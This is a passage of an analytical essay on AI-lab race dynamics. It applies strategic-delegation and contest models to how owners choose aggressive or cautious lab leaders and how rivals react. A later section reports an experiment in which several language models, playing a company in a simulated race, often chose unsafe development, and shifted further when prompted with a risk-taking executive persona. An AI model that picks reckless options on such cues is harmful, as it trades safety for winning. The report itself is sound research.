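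Englmaier and Reisinger's result seems a weak guide to AI labs, because a lab's leaders would have to adopt a rival leader's mistaken view of the rival's own technology. If they thought the rival's new chief executive was mistaken, they would have no reason to adopt that view.

Whether owners want aggressive managers also depends on whether they choose separately. *Hiring Biased Managers* (Lee, Wang and Wu, 2025) considers owners who each choose the type of manager they would want every owner to choose. These owners hire relatively conservative managers under both price and quantity competition.

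### When rivals learn from each other's research

Research often helps competitors as well as the firm that pays for it. For example, a lab that publishes a better training method saves other labs the trouble of finding it. *Ambiguity between Pirate Incentive and Collective Desirability within Semi-delegation Pattern* (Zhao and Zhang, 2015) models these spillovers in a standard way. If firm 1 cuts its own unit cost by x₁ through research, firm 2's cost falls by λx₁, where λ (lambda) is zero if nothing leaks and close to one if almost everything does.

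*R&D in a strategic delegation game* (Zhang and Zhang, 1997) analysed how spillovers affect delegation, but Kopel and Riegler (2006), in *R&D in a strategic delegation game revisited*, found errors in its derivations and gave counterexamples to its main propositions. Zhang and Zhang had reported that owners push managers towards sales when spillovers are small, which raises research and output, and penalise them for sales when spillovers are large, which lowers both. They had also reported that firms with managers always earn less than firms run by their owners, a result Kopel and Riegler found puzzling. According to Zhao and Zhang, the mistake was in the equations for the owners' choice of contract.

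*Delegation in an R&D Game with Spillovers* (Kopel and Riegler, 2008) then gave the corrected results for firms that compete on quantity. Without spillovers, both owners appoint aggressive managers, who do more research and earn less profit than the owners would have themselves. The same happens with spillovers if production is initially expensive. But if production is initially cheap, spillovers sometimes lead owners to appoint managers and discourage them from being aggressive. Research and output then fall and profits rise, but society as a whole is worse off.

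Spillovers weaken the case for an aggressive manager because a firm's extra research also makes its rival a stronger competitor. They could matter a good deal between AI labs, which learn from each other's publications and products. The result that social welfare falls is harder to apply to AI, because it comes from a market where more research only makes goods cheaper and can't cause a disaster.

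### Driving the rival out

The models so far let even a badly beaten firm sell something, or let luck rescue it. In a contest, where firms spend resources to win a prize or a share of one, an aggressive manager can make the other side give up altogether. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, give each firm a share of the market equal to its share of total spending. If the market is worth S and firm i spends μᵢ (mu), manager i maximises

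$$\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_1+\mu_2}\,S - \alpha_i \mu_i$$

The weight α works as it did in the pay contracts, so a low α makes spending look cheap to the manager.

When the market is worth 100 and both managers maximise profit, each firm spends 25 and earns 25. Neither owner can then gain by changing the weight α, because the rival barely reacts to a small change in spending near an even split. But Kräkel and Sliwka's formulas also imply that any pair of weights adding up to 2 is an equilibrium for two equal firms.

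| α of each manager | Spending of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 37.5 and 12.5 | 37.5 and 12.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 50 and 0 | 50 and 0 |

As manager 1 becomes more aggressive, owner 2 wants a more timid manager, until firm 2 drops out. Total spending is 50 in every row, so delegation changes who wins without making the contest more intense. A manager with α = 0 doesn't care how much the firm spends, and in the last row spends just enough to keep the other firm out.

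This outcome depends on owner 2 having hired someone who counts every cost double. If manager 2 weighed costs normally, manager 1 would have to spend 100, the full value of the market, to keep firm 2 out, and owner 1 would earn nothing. If both managers had α at zero, each would always want to outspend the other, and no equilibrium would exist. An owner who appoints an extreme leader in the hope that the rival will give up therefore takes a large risk.

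With three firms, Kräkel and Sliwka also find a symmetric equilibrium in which each owner sets α at 5/6 and each firm's profit falls from 11.1 to 6.7.

*R&D spillovers and strategic delegation in oligopolistic contests* (Kräkel, 2004) adds research spillovers. There are again several lopsided equilibria in which one owner rewards sales so heavily that the other firm leaves the market. Without spillovers, a firm with a manager has a strong advantage over one run by its owner, and each owner does best to delegate regardless of what the other does, as long as managers aren't too expensive. With complete spillovers, collusive outcomes become much more likely and delegation matters less.

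### Four reasons a lab leader may seem aggressive

A lab leader may seem aggressive because the leader values winning more than the owner does, minds a rival's victory more, thinks a catastrophe less likely, or thinks the lab is further ahead than it is. These differences don't all have the same effect on speed. Suppose a leader must decide whether to bring a launch forward by one month. Ignoring the rival's reaction, the benefit to weigh is

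$$\text{rise in chance of winning} \times (\text{value of winning} - \text{value of losing})$$

and the cost is the rise in the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose two labs are level, and luck could move each lab's finishing date by up to six months either way, with every date in that range equally likely. Going one month faster then raises a lab's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. The owner values winning at 100 and a rival's victory at 40, so the expected gain is 8% of the 60-point difference, or 4.8. The faster launch also adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, which the owner counts as a loss of 500, so the expected loss is 5.0. The owner would narrowly decide to wait.

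| Leader | Benefit | Cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the owner | 4.8 | 5.0 | wait |
| Values winning at 120 | 6.4 | 5.0 | go faster |
| Values a rival's victory at only 20 | 6.4 | 5.0 | go faster |
| Thinks the added risk is half a point | 4.8 | 2.5 | go faster |
| Thinks the lab is six months ahead | 2.3 | 5.0 | wait |

The leader who imagines a six-month lead already expects to win about 88% of the time and thinks that going faster would add less than four points. If going faster added 0.8 of a point of risk, it would need to raise the chance of winning by more than 4.0 points to be worthwhile. The owner would then choose to go faster, but this leader would still wait. Someone who boasts in public about the lab's lead may therefore be cautious as a leader.

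The effect reverses if the lab is behind. If the lab is six months behind but its leader thinks it is level, the leader estimates the benefit of going faster at 4.8 when it is actually 2.7. At a cost of 4.0, the leader would go faster and the owner would not. Leaders who are optimistic about what extra effort can achieve also tend to go faster, whatever the lab's position. For example, if a month's worth of extra spending seemed likely to gain two months, it would look almost twice as valuable to a lab level with its rival.

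## Whether AI labs answer a rival's speed with more speed or less

The launch example held the rival's pace fixed. In a real race the rival reacts, so an owner choosing between an aggressive and a cautious leader needs to know whether the rival will respond to a faster pace by speeding up or slowing down. Most models of risky technology races don't specify the slope of this reaction curve, but their assumptions usually imply one.

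### When a reckless rival is a reason to hurry

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

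Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, each team then chooses the safety level

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Two teams with μ and e both at 1 choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't give a reaction curve, but one follows from their payoffs. If there are two teams and team 2 is the less careful, team 1's best safety level is

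$$s_1 = \frac{\mu + (3-2e)\,s_2}{3}$$

The term 3 − 2e is positive for any e between 0 and 1, so the teams' safety levels are strategic complements. For example, if μ and e are both 1 and team 2 cuts its safety level from 0.5 to 0.2, team 1 does best to cut its own from 0.5 to 0.4. This happens because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. A reckless rival makes winning less likely, so the team has less to lose by taking risks.

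Lower enmity makes teams safer, but it also makes them react more strongly. With e and μ both at 0.5, the two teams again start at 0.5, but the same cut by team 2 now leads team 1 to drop to 0.3. A team that wouldn't much mind losing to a careful rival has good reason to mind more if that rival becomes reckless. Labs on friendly terms could therefore react more to an aggressive appointment than enemies would.

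Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that credible restraint by one firm leads the others to show more restraint. A likely reason is that losing to a careful competitor is less frightening. The Harris School of Public Policy adds that a government project designed to put safety first could have the same effect on private firms. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

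In their model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only while the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing at an expected loss "because other firms are racing", as Dziuda explains. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that any AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and that every firm loses 200 in a disaster. Winning is then worth 60 − 80 = −20, and losing to a rival is worth −80. A firm with no rivals would stay out and get 0, but if someone else is going to build AGI anyway, the firm would rather lose 20 than 80.

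The same cutoff determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few competitors, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. When the number of competitors exceeds the cutoff, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about the race between the United States and China. Waiting usually protects someone with a risky project. A property developer who is unsure about the ground, for example, can delay building until the survey is done. But if a catastrophe would ruin everyone and is equally likely whoever moves first, waiting protects neither side, and each is left with the fear that the other will get there first.

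How a lab responds to a rival's speed depends largely on what winning would achieve. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team can protect itself from a reckless rival by beating it. A lab's leaders might reasonably doubt this, since winning would offer much less protection if the rival could still finish its own dangerous system a few months later.

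### When the reaction depends on the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which every lab adds to the danger, whichever one wins. The race covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

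Three racing labs each spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would each spend 0.06% of their computing power on that research, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50% research share. The model's contribution is the comparison with the common rule. The rule still helps if racing is much less dangerous than the scenario assumes, lowering a 25% risk to 3.8%.

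Gan measures the pressure to race by how much another month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3. Of this, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, and 0.5 from the fact that each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 7.5 comes from competition for a commercial prize, because a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

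Only this prize determines how rivals react to one another. A faster rival lowers everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion whatever speed a lab chooses, so the added danger doesn't change the lab's best speed. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team could, by winning, prevent a reckless rival from causing a disaster.

Let Π (pi) be the value of the prize, B the value that every surviving lab keeps even if it loses, and N the number of labs. If the labs are level and one of them slows down slightly, Gan shows that the others slow down too when

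$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up when the left side is smaller. With two labs, any prize is large enough for them to slow down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times B. The figure is 8 for four labs and 15 for five.

When one lab holds back, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. With three or more labs, each rival also has a reason to speed up, because its chance of winning moves closer to even, where a month's head start shifts the odds most. When two labs are level, each already has an even chance of winning, so only the reason to slow down remains.

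In Gan's main example, there are three labs and the prize is worth exactly 3 times B, so a small change by one lab has no effect on the others, but larger restraint by one does slow the others.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of each rival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if every lab used the first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
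| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that almost stops its research cuts the risk by 18 points, about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. Most of that comes from the lab's own restraint, and only about 4 points come from the rivals' reaction. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to 61% even if the rivals kept their research share at 50%. In this case, appointing a cautious leader would do little to make the rest of the industry more cautious.

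Choosing an aggressive leader to frighten rivals would work no better. Gan doesn't report this case, but the same formulas cover it. If one lab raised its research share from 50% to the maximum of 95%, it would finish about three and a half months early. Each rival's chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 30%, and the rival's best research share would hardly change.

The number of labs has a larger effect. Two racing labs would each spend 11% of their computing power on research and finish in about 28 months, while four would each spend 95% and finish in under 15 months. Gan assumes here that a new lab adds computing power but doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given research share. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as labs are added, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

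The contest also disappears if every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research raises the hazard for all of them, so labs slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which brings back part of the contest.

### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

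In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from a head start as it did before. It could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share to 75%, which is all the computing power they would have left. Under a common rule on speed, the same share for safety would bring the risk down to about 4%.

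If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would again race faster, which would undo between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, which might catch dangerous systems that a lab would otherwise have released. But the calculation of the accord's effect on the incentive to race seems convincing, because nothing in the accord makes arriving first less valuable.

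In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it can't pause when it pulls ahead or speed up when a rival comes close. Real labs can do both, and their position in the race may then matter as much as the prize.

### Leading, level and behind

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold, representing how much capability the world can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced firm.

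Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and that safety advances at 60% of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 5% a year. If both pace themselves, keeping level with the safety threshold, their profits grow by about 3%. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, both firms are better off pacing if that hazard exceeds about 2% a year.

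If two firms are equally advanced and one pauses while the other races on, the danger stays the same because it depends on the firm in front. The firm that paused only loses profit. So if either firm expects the other to race, it is better off racing too.

Pacing can work because neither firm would stay ahead for long. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the leader risks disaster for only a temporary rise in profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that this holds firms back only if the risk of disaster is high enough.

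- At a low hazard, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If firms are also impatient enough, endless racing is the only possible outcome for two firms that start level at the safety threshold.
- At an intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
- At a high hazard, only pacing survives.

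The middle case is the most interesting for an owner because the same two firms, with the same technology, could end up in either equilibrium, and a leader's reputation might influence which one they expect. At a high hazard, a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival were certain to keep racing, because pausing reduces the danger at least until the rival catches up. A firm that is level or behind can't reduce the danger this way.

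A higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour restraint. Yet racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI. Secrecy makes restraint harder. Labs often have internal systems well ahead of the ones they have released, which Fudenberg and Koh model as a delay before rivals can see a new capability. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking away more tempting.

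Armstrong and colleagues found a different drawback to knowing where rivals stand. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as letting the safer leader win. The leader takes more risk as its rival gets closer, so if the lead shrank to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, this openness raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

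These two results don't really conflict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once, so they can use what they know about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also respond when another firm breaks away, and information makes that response faster.

A close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose technical knowledge grows by chance. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risk.

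If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning even with a gamble, it holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the trailing state isn't too far behind, it cuts corners on safety, because a gamble now may be its best chance. The risk then falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those slightly behind are the most tempted to cheat. They add that a capable laggard may also push the leader to take more risk, partly because the leader could prevent the laggard from causing a disaster by winning first.

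In their calculations, the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. States in that range avoid the riskiest versions only if they expect the other side to do the same, much like the firms at an intermediate hazard.

Making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely over the whole race if it leads states to use more powerful versions sooner. In one example with low enmity, one state starts ahead, and each use of the most powerful version available carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state uses the technology until they are level, and even then they use a weaker version. If it is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have, so lowering the risk per use from 21% to 16% can increase the total risk.

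A rival's speed may also be a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. A strong advantage from being first leads firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves.

In that second case, deployment decisions are strategic substitutes. An aggressive leader who rushed out a product would make the rival wait, but the rival would benefit from waiting because it could see what went wrong. The owner would have influenced the rival but perhaps gained very little. This seems more likely for a new product than for the research behind it, since labs can watch one another's products much more easily.

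### How people react

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested some of these reactions on people. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Participants played in pairs, with each player running a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had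 chosen unsafe development in half of the rounds had a 45% chance of ending with nothing.

The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90% and when it was 60%, though they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, also did not predict how they played.

A rival's last move was a much better guide to what a player would do next. The main analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players who had just seen their rival choose unsafe had roughly twice the odds of doing the same, which points to strategic complements. Someone who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half of the time would do so about 65% to 70% of the time.

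Falling behind had a weaker effect than the title suggests. When both players had just played safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had themselves just chosen unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

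All of these findings come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. In the type of analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the reaction to a rival's unsafe move was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The direction of the reaction fits most of the theory, but its size is uncertain.

The experiment also lacked a shared hazard. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, and someone who lost the race faced no risk, so players had no reason to fear a reckless rival except as a competitor. If people in a real race also feared a disaster caused by a rival, they might hurry to finish first, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or become more careful, and the experiment can't show which they would do.

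### How language models react

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

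The AI models also reacted to different things. The researchers trained a statistical model on each group's decisions to find out what best predicted a player's next move. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose position in the race mattered far more.

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy of itself, so the two made the same moves without either having to respond to the other. The model's score of 43% can therefore be mistaken for a strong reaction to its rival. Similarly, if two real labs speed up together, an outsider can't tell whether one is reacting to the other or both are reacting to the same news.

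In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano seemed to behave as the human study suggests, choosing the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when the researchers described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so the companies in front tend to be those that were already playing unsafely. That probably explains the reversal, rather than any effect of being ahead.

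The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This mostly reflects that language models follow instructions, so it offers little support for choosing leaders by temperament. Among the human players, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

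It's also doubtful that the models understood the game well. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model that makes such mistakes may still produce moves that look strategic.

### The slope in each model

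The table shows whether a lab, firm, state or player raises or lowers its own speed or risk-taking when a rival's rises. Where a source doesn't state this slope, the last column gives the slope that its assumptions or results imply.

| Source | Condition | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Up (complements) |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A firm credibly commits to caution | Up |
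| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Ruin is equally likely whoever is first | Up |
| Gan | Two level labs, or more labs and a large prize | Up |
| Gan | Three or more level labs and a small prize | Down (substitutes) |
| Gan | Main example with three labs | Flat for small changes; rivals slow partway if one lab nearly stops |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Low hazard, impatient firms level at the safety threshold | Flat; both race |
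| Fudenberg and Koh | Intermediate hazard, firms level | Up |
| Fudenberg and Koh | High hazard | Varies with position; a leader may slow even if its rival races |
| Stafford and colleagues | Moderate temptation to cut corners | Up |
| Stafford and colleagues | Moderate enmity, or a laggard with little chance | The laggard holds back |
| Choi and colleagues | Strong advantage from being first | Up |
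| Choi and colleagues | Firms can learn from a rival's deployment | Down |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | People, after a rival's unsafe move | Up, from exploratory analysis |
| Pham and colleagues | Language models, after a rival's unsafe move | Differs by model |

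## How chosen leaders change the outcome of an AI race

Published race models differ on whether a lab speeds up or slows down when its rival goes faster, so an owner has to consider both cases. The two small models below use invented numbers for illustration. The first takes the slope of the labs' reaction curves as given, while the second derives it from a contest in which either lab's speed can destroy the prize.

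### Hiring for a taste for speed

Two labs run at speeds s₁ and s₂. The owner of lab i, whose rival is lab j, gets

$$U_i = 5 + s_i - \frac{s_i^2}{2} + g\,s_i s_j - 2s_j$$

If both labs choose a speed of 0, each owner gets a payoff of 5. Some speed is worthwhile, but its drawbacks and risks grow faster than its benefits, so an owner whose rival chose 0 would choose 1. Each unit of the rival's speed lowers the owner's payoff by 2, partly because it makes the rival more likely to win and partly because it makes a disaster more likely. The number g measures how much the rival's speed adds to the value of the lab's own speed.

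The leader wants what the owner wants, plus an extra tᵢ for each unit of speed. An aggressive leader has a positive tᵢ and a cautious leader a negative one. The leader's best speed is

$$s_i = 1 + t_i + g\,s_j$$

so g is the slope of the reaction curve. The labs' speeds are strategic substitutes if g is negative and strategic complements if it is positive.

Suppose the owner picks a slightly keener leader, who raises the lab's speed by one small step. The leader already goes tᵢ faster than the owner would, so the step costs the owner tᵢ times its size. The rival meanwhile changes its own speed by g times the step, and each unit of that change is worth gsᵢ − 2 to the owner. The owner stops looking for a keener leader when the two effects cancel:

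$$t_i = g\,(g\,s_i - 2)$$

The bracket is negative as long as the rival's speed hurts the owner. A negative g therefore gives a positive tᵢ, and a positive g gives a negative one. If both owners follow this rule, each lab's speed is

$$s = \frac{1-2g}{1-g-g^2}$$

compared with 1/(1 − g) when the leaders simply share their owners' goals.

When g is −0.4, both owners choose leaders with a t of 1.03, who value the first unit of speed about twice as much as their owners do. When g is +0.4, both choose leaders with a t of −0.73, who value the first unit about a quarter as much as their owners do.

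| | Speeds of labs 1 and 2 | Payoffs of owners 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes (g = −0.4)** | | |
| Both leaders share their owners' goals | 0.71 and 0.71 | 3.83 and 3.83 |
| Only lab 1 has an aggressive leader | 1.94 and 0.22 | 4.44 and 1.14 |
| Both labs have aggressive leaders | 1.45 and 1.45 | 1.65 and 1.65 |
| **Complements (g = +0.4)** | | |
| Both leaders share their owners' goals | 1.67 and 1.67 | 3.06 and 3.06 |
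| Only lab 1 has a cautious leader | 0.80 and 1.32 | 3.26 and 4.27 |
| Both labs have cautious leaders | 0.45 and 0.45 | 4.52 and 4.52 |

When the leaders' choices are strategic substitutes, the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with less than half of what they had. The risk of disaster doubles if it rises in proportion to total speed.

Under complements, both owners gain, and the risk falls by almost three quarters. An owner who alone chooses a cautious leader gains only 0.21, while the rival's owner gains 1.21 without doing anything. But the rival's owner still does better by also choosing a cautious leader (4.52) than by free-riding (4.27), so free-riding doesn't prevent the shared gain here.

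These sizes mean little, since at a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.4, for example, the chosen leaders would stop both labs. The direction is more reliable, but it depends on the owner knowing the slope. Suppose the rival's leader shares its owner's goals, and owner 1 thinks slopes of −0.4 and +0.4 are equally likely. Hiring an aggressive leader would gain 0.61 for owner 1 if the slope is negative and lose 1.17 if it is positive. Hiring a cautious leader would gain 0.21 if the slope is positive and lose 0.83 if it is negative. Both choices lose on average, so an owner this unsure should hire a leader who shares its goals.

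The rule also applies only when the rival's speed hurts the owner. Suppose each unit of that speed did direct harm of 0.5 instead of 2, perhaps because the rival publishes useful research. With g at +0.4, the rival's speed would help the owner on balance, and each owner would want a slightly aggressive leader to encourage the rival to go faster.

### Investors with a stake in the rival

Some owners have money in more than one lab. An investor who holds 10% of one lab and 4% of its rival, for example, gains 40p from the rival for every pound gained by an equal rise in the first lab's value. Suppose that each lab's owner is an investor of this kind, who maximises its own lab's payoff plus w times the rival's. In the example w is 0.4. When both investors choose leaders, the condition becomes

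$$t = \frac{(g+w)(g\,s-2)}{1+g\,w}$$

Here t is still measured relative to someone who cares only about the leader's own lab, and t is positive only if −g is larger than w. The investor wants the rival to slow down, which favours a fast leader under substitutes, but also loses money when a fast leader hurts the rival.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (g = −0.4) | Chosen t | Speed of each lab | Payoff from each lab |
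|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.09 | 2.83 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 3.83 |
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.31 | 4.60 |

At a weight of 0.4 the two motives cancel, and each investor hires a leader who ignores the rival's interests. That leader is still more aggressive than the investor would be. If the investors ran the labs themselves, each would choose a speed of only 0.13, and each lab would be worth 4.86 instead of 3.83. Under complements both motives favour caution, so a stake in the rival strengthens the case for a cautious leader.

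This assumes that the investor controls the appointment and gives full weight to the second stake. Only data on common ownership can show how often shareholders do that. A fund with 4% of a lab may also have no say in who runs it.

### Boards with a safety mission

A board might instead count harm to people outside both labs. Suppose it subtracts h for each unit of either lab's speed. If the board ran the lab itself, its taste for speed would be −h. It chooses a leader with

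$$t_i = -h + g\,(g\,s_i - 2 - h)$$

The second term is negative under complements and positive under substitutes, so the board hires someone more cautious than itself in the first case and less cautious in the second. Because the board cares about outsiders, it dislikes the rival's speed as well as its own lab's, and so has more to gain from making the rival slow down.

When g is −0.4 and h is 0.5, two such boards would each choose a speed of 0.36 if they ran the labs themselves, but the leaders they choose go at 1.21. Each board's payoff, counting the harm to outsiders, falls from 4.17 to 1.26, a loss of 2.91. Two boards with no such mission lose less from the same dilemma, 2.17 each. When g is +0.4, even an h of 0.1 cuts each lab's speed from 1.50 to 0.14 once the boards choose leaders.

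A mission board might also face an ordinary owner. Under substitutes, with h at 0.5 for the board and zero for the owner, their labs would go at speeds of 0.12 and 0.95 without strategic appointments. Strategic appointments raise those speeds to 0.99 and 1.67. The mission board's lab is still slower, but it goes faster than the ordinary owner's lab would have gone without them. Someone who saw only the appointment might conclude that the board had abandoned its mission.

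That result depends on the rival slowing down. If the board misjudges how the rival will respond, its leader causes the harm the board wanted to prevent and brings no benefit in return. An owner concerned about outsiders has more reason than an ordinary owner to avoid this mistake.

An owner's other concerns can greatly affect the outcome even without a strategic appointment. In the three-lab example, each lab counts a third of the hazard that its own research adds and spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Gan calculates that if each lab counted all of that hazard but still wanted the prize, rather like a mission board that hopes to win, the research share would fall to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. If each lab still counted only a third of its hazard, but speed no longer affected who won, the share would be 0.33% and the risk 12%.

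An investor with equal stakes in every lab would have both reasons to slow down, because it would count the full hazard and wouldn't care which lab won. Its choice would effectively be Gan's common rule, which carries a 6% risk. If racing carried only a 25% risk, counting the full hazard would slow the labs more than removing the prize for speed would. Gan's payoffs exclude losses to anyone outside the labs, so a board that counted those losses would want to go even slower.

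### A contest whose prize can be destroyed

The second model drops the assumed slope. The prize is worth 1, and a lab's chance of winning is its share of total speed. Each unit of total speed also adds k to the chance of a disaster, which destroys the prize for everyone. Owner 1 gets

$$\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}\,\bigl(1-k(s_1+s_2)\bigr) = \frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2} - k\,s_1$$

On the right-hand side, the hazard is now a penalty that depends only on the lab's own speed. A faster rival makes a disaster more likely but also leaves owner 1 with less to lose, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The rival's speed still hurts owner 1 by making a win less likely.

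The leaders act on a perceived hazard instead of the true one. A leader with m₁ below k underestimates the danger or doesn't much mind it, and one with m₁ above k does the opposite. If the two leaders then compete, total speed is 1/(m₁ + m₂) and lab 1 wins with probability m₂/(m₁ + m₂). Writing M for m₁ + m₂, owner 1's payoff is

$$\frac{m_2}{M}\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)$$

For any m₂ below 2k, this is highest when M equals 2k. Owner 2's calculation leads to the same total, so every pair of leaders whose perceived hazards add up to 2k is an equilibrium. Total speed is always 1/(2k) and the risk of disaster is always 50%. With k at 1, the possibilities include these:

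| Perceived hazard of leaders 1 and 2 | Chance of winning if there is no disaster | Risk of disaster | Payoffs of owners 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 75% and 25% | 50% | 0.375 and 0.125 |
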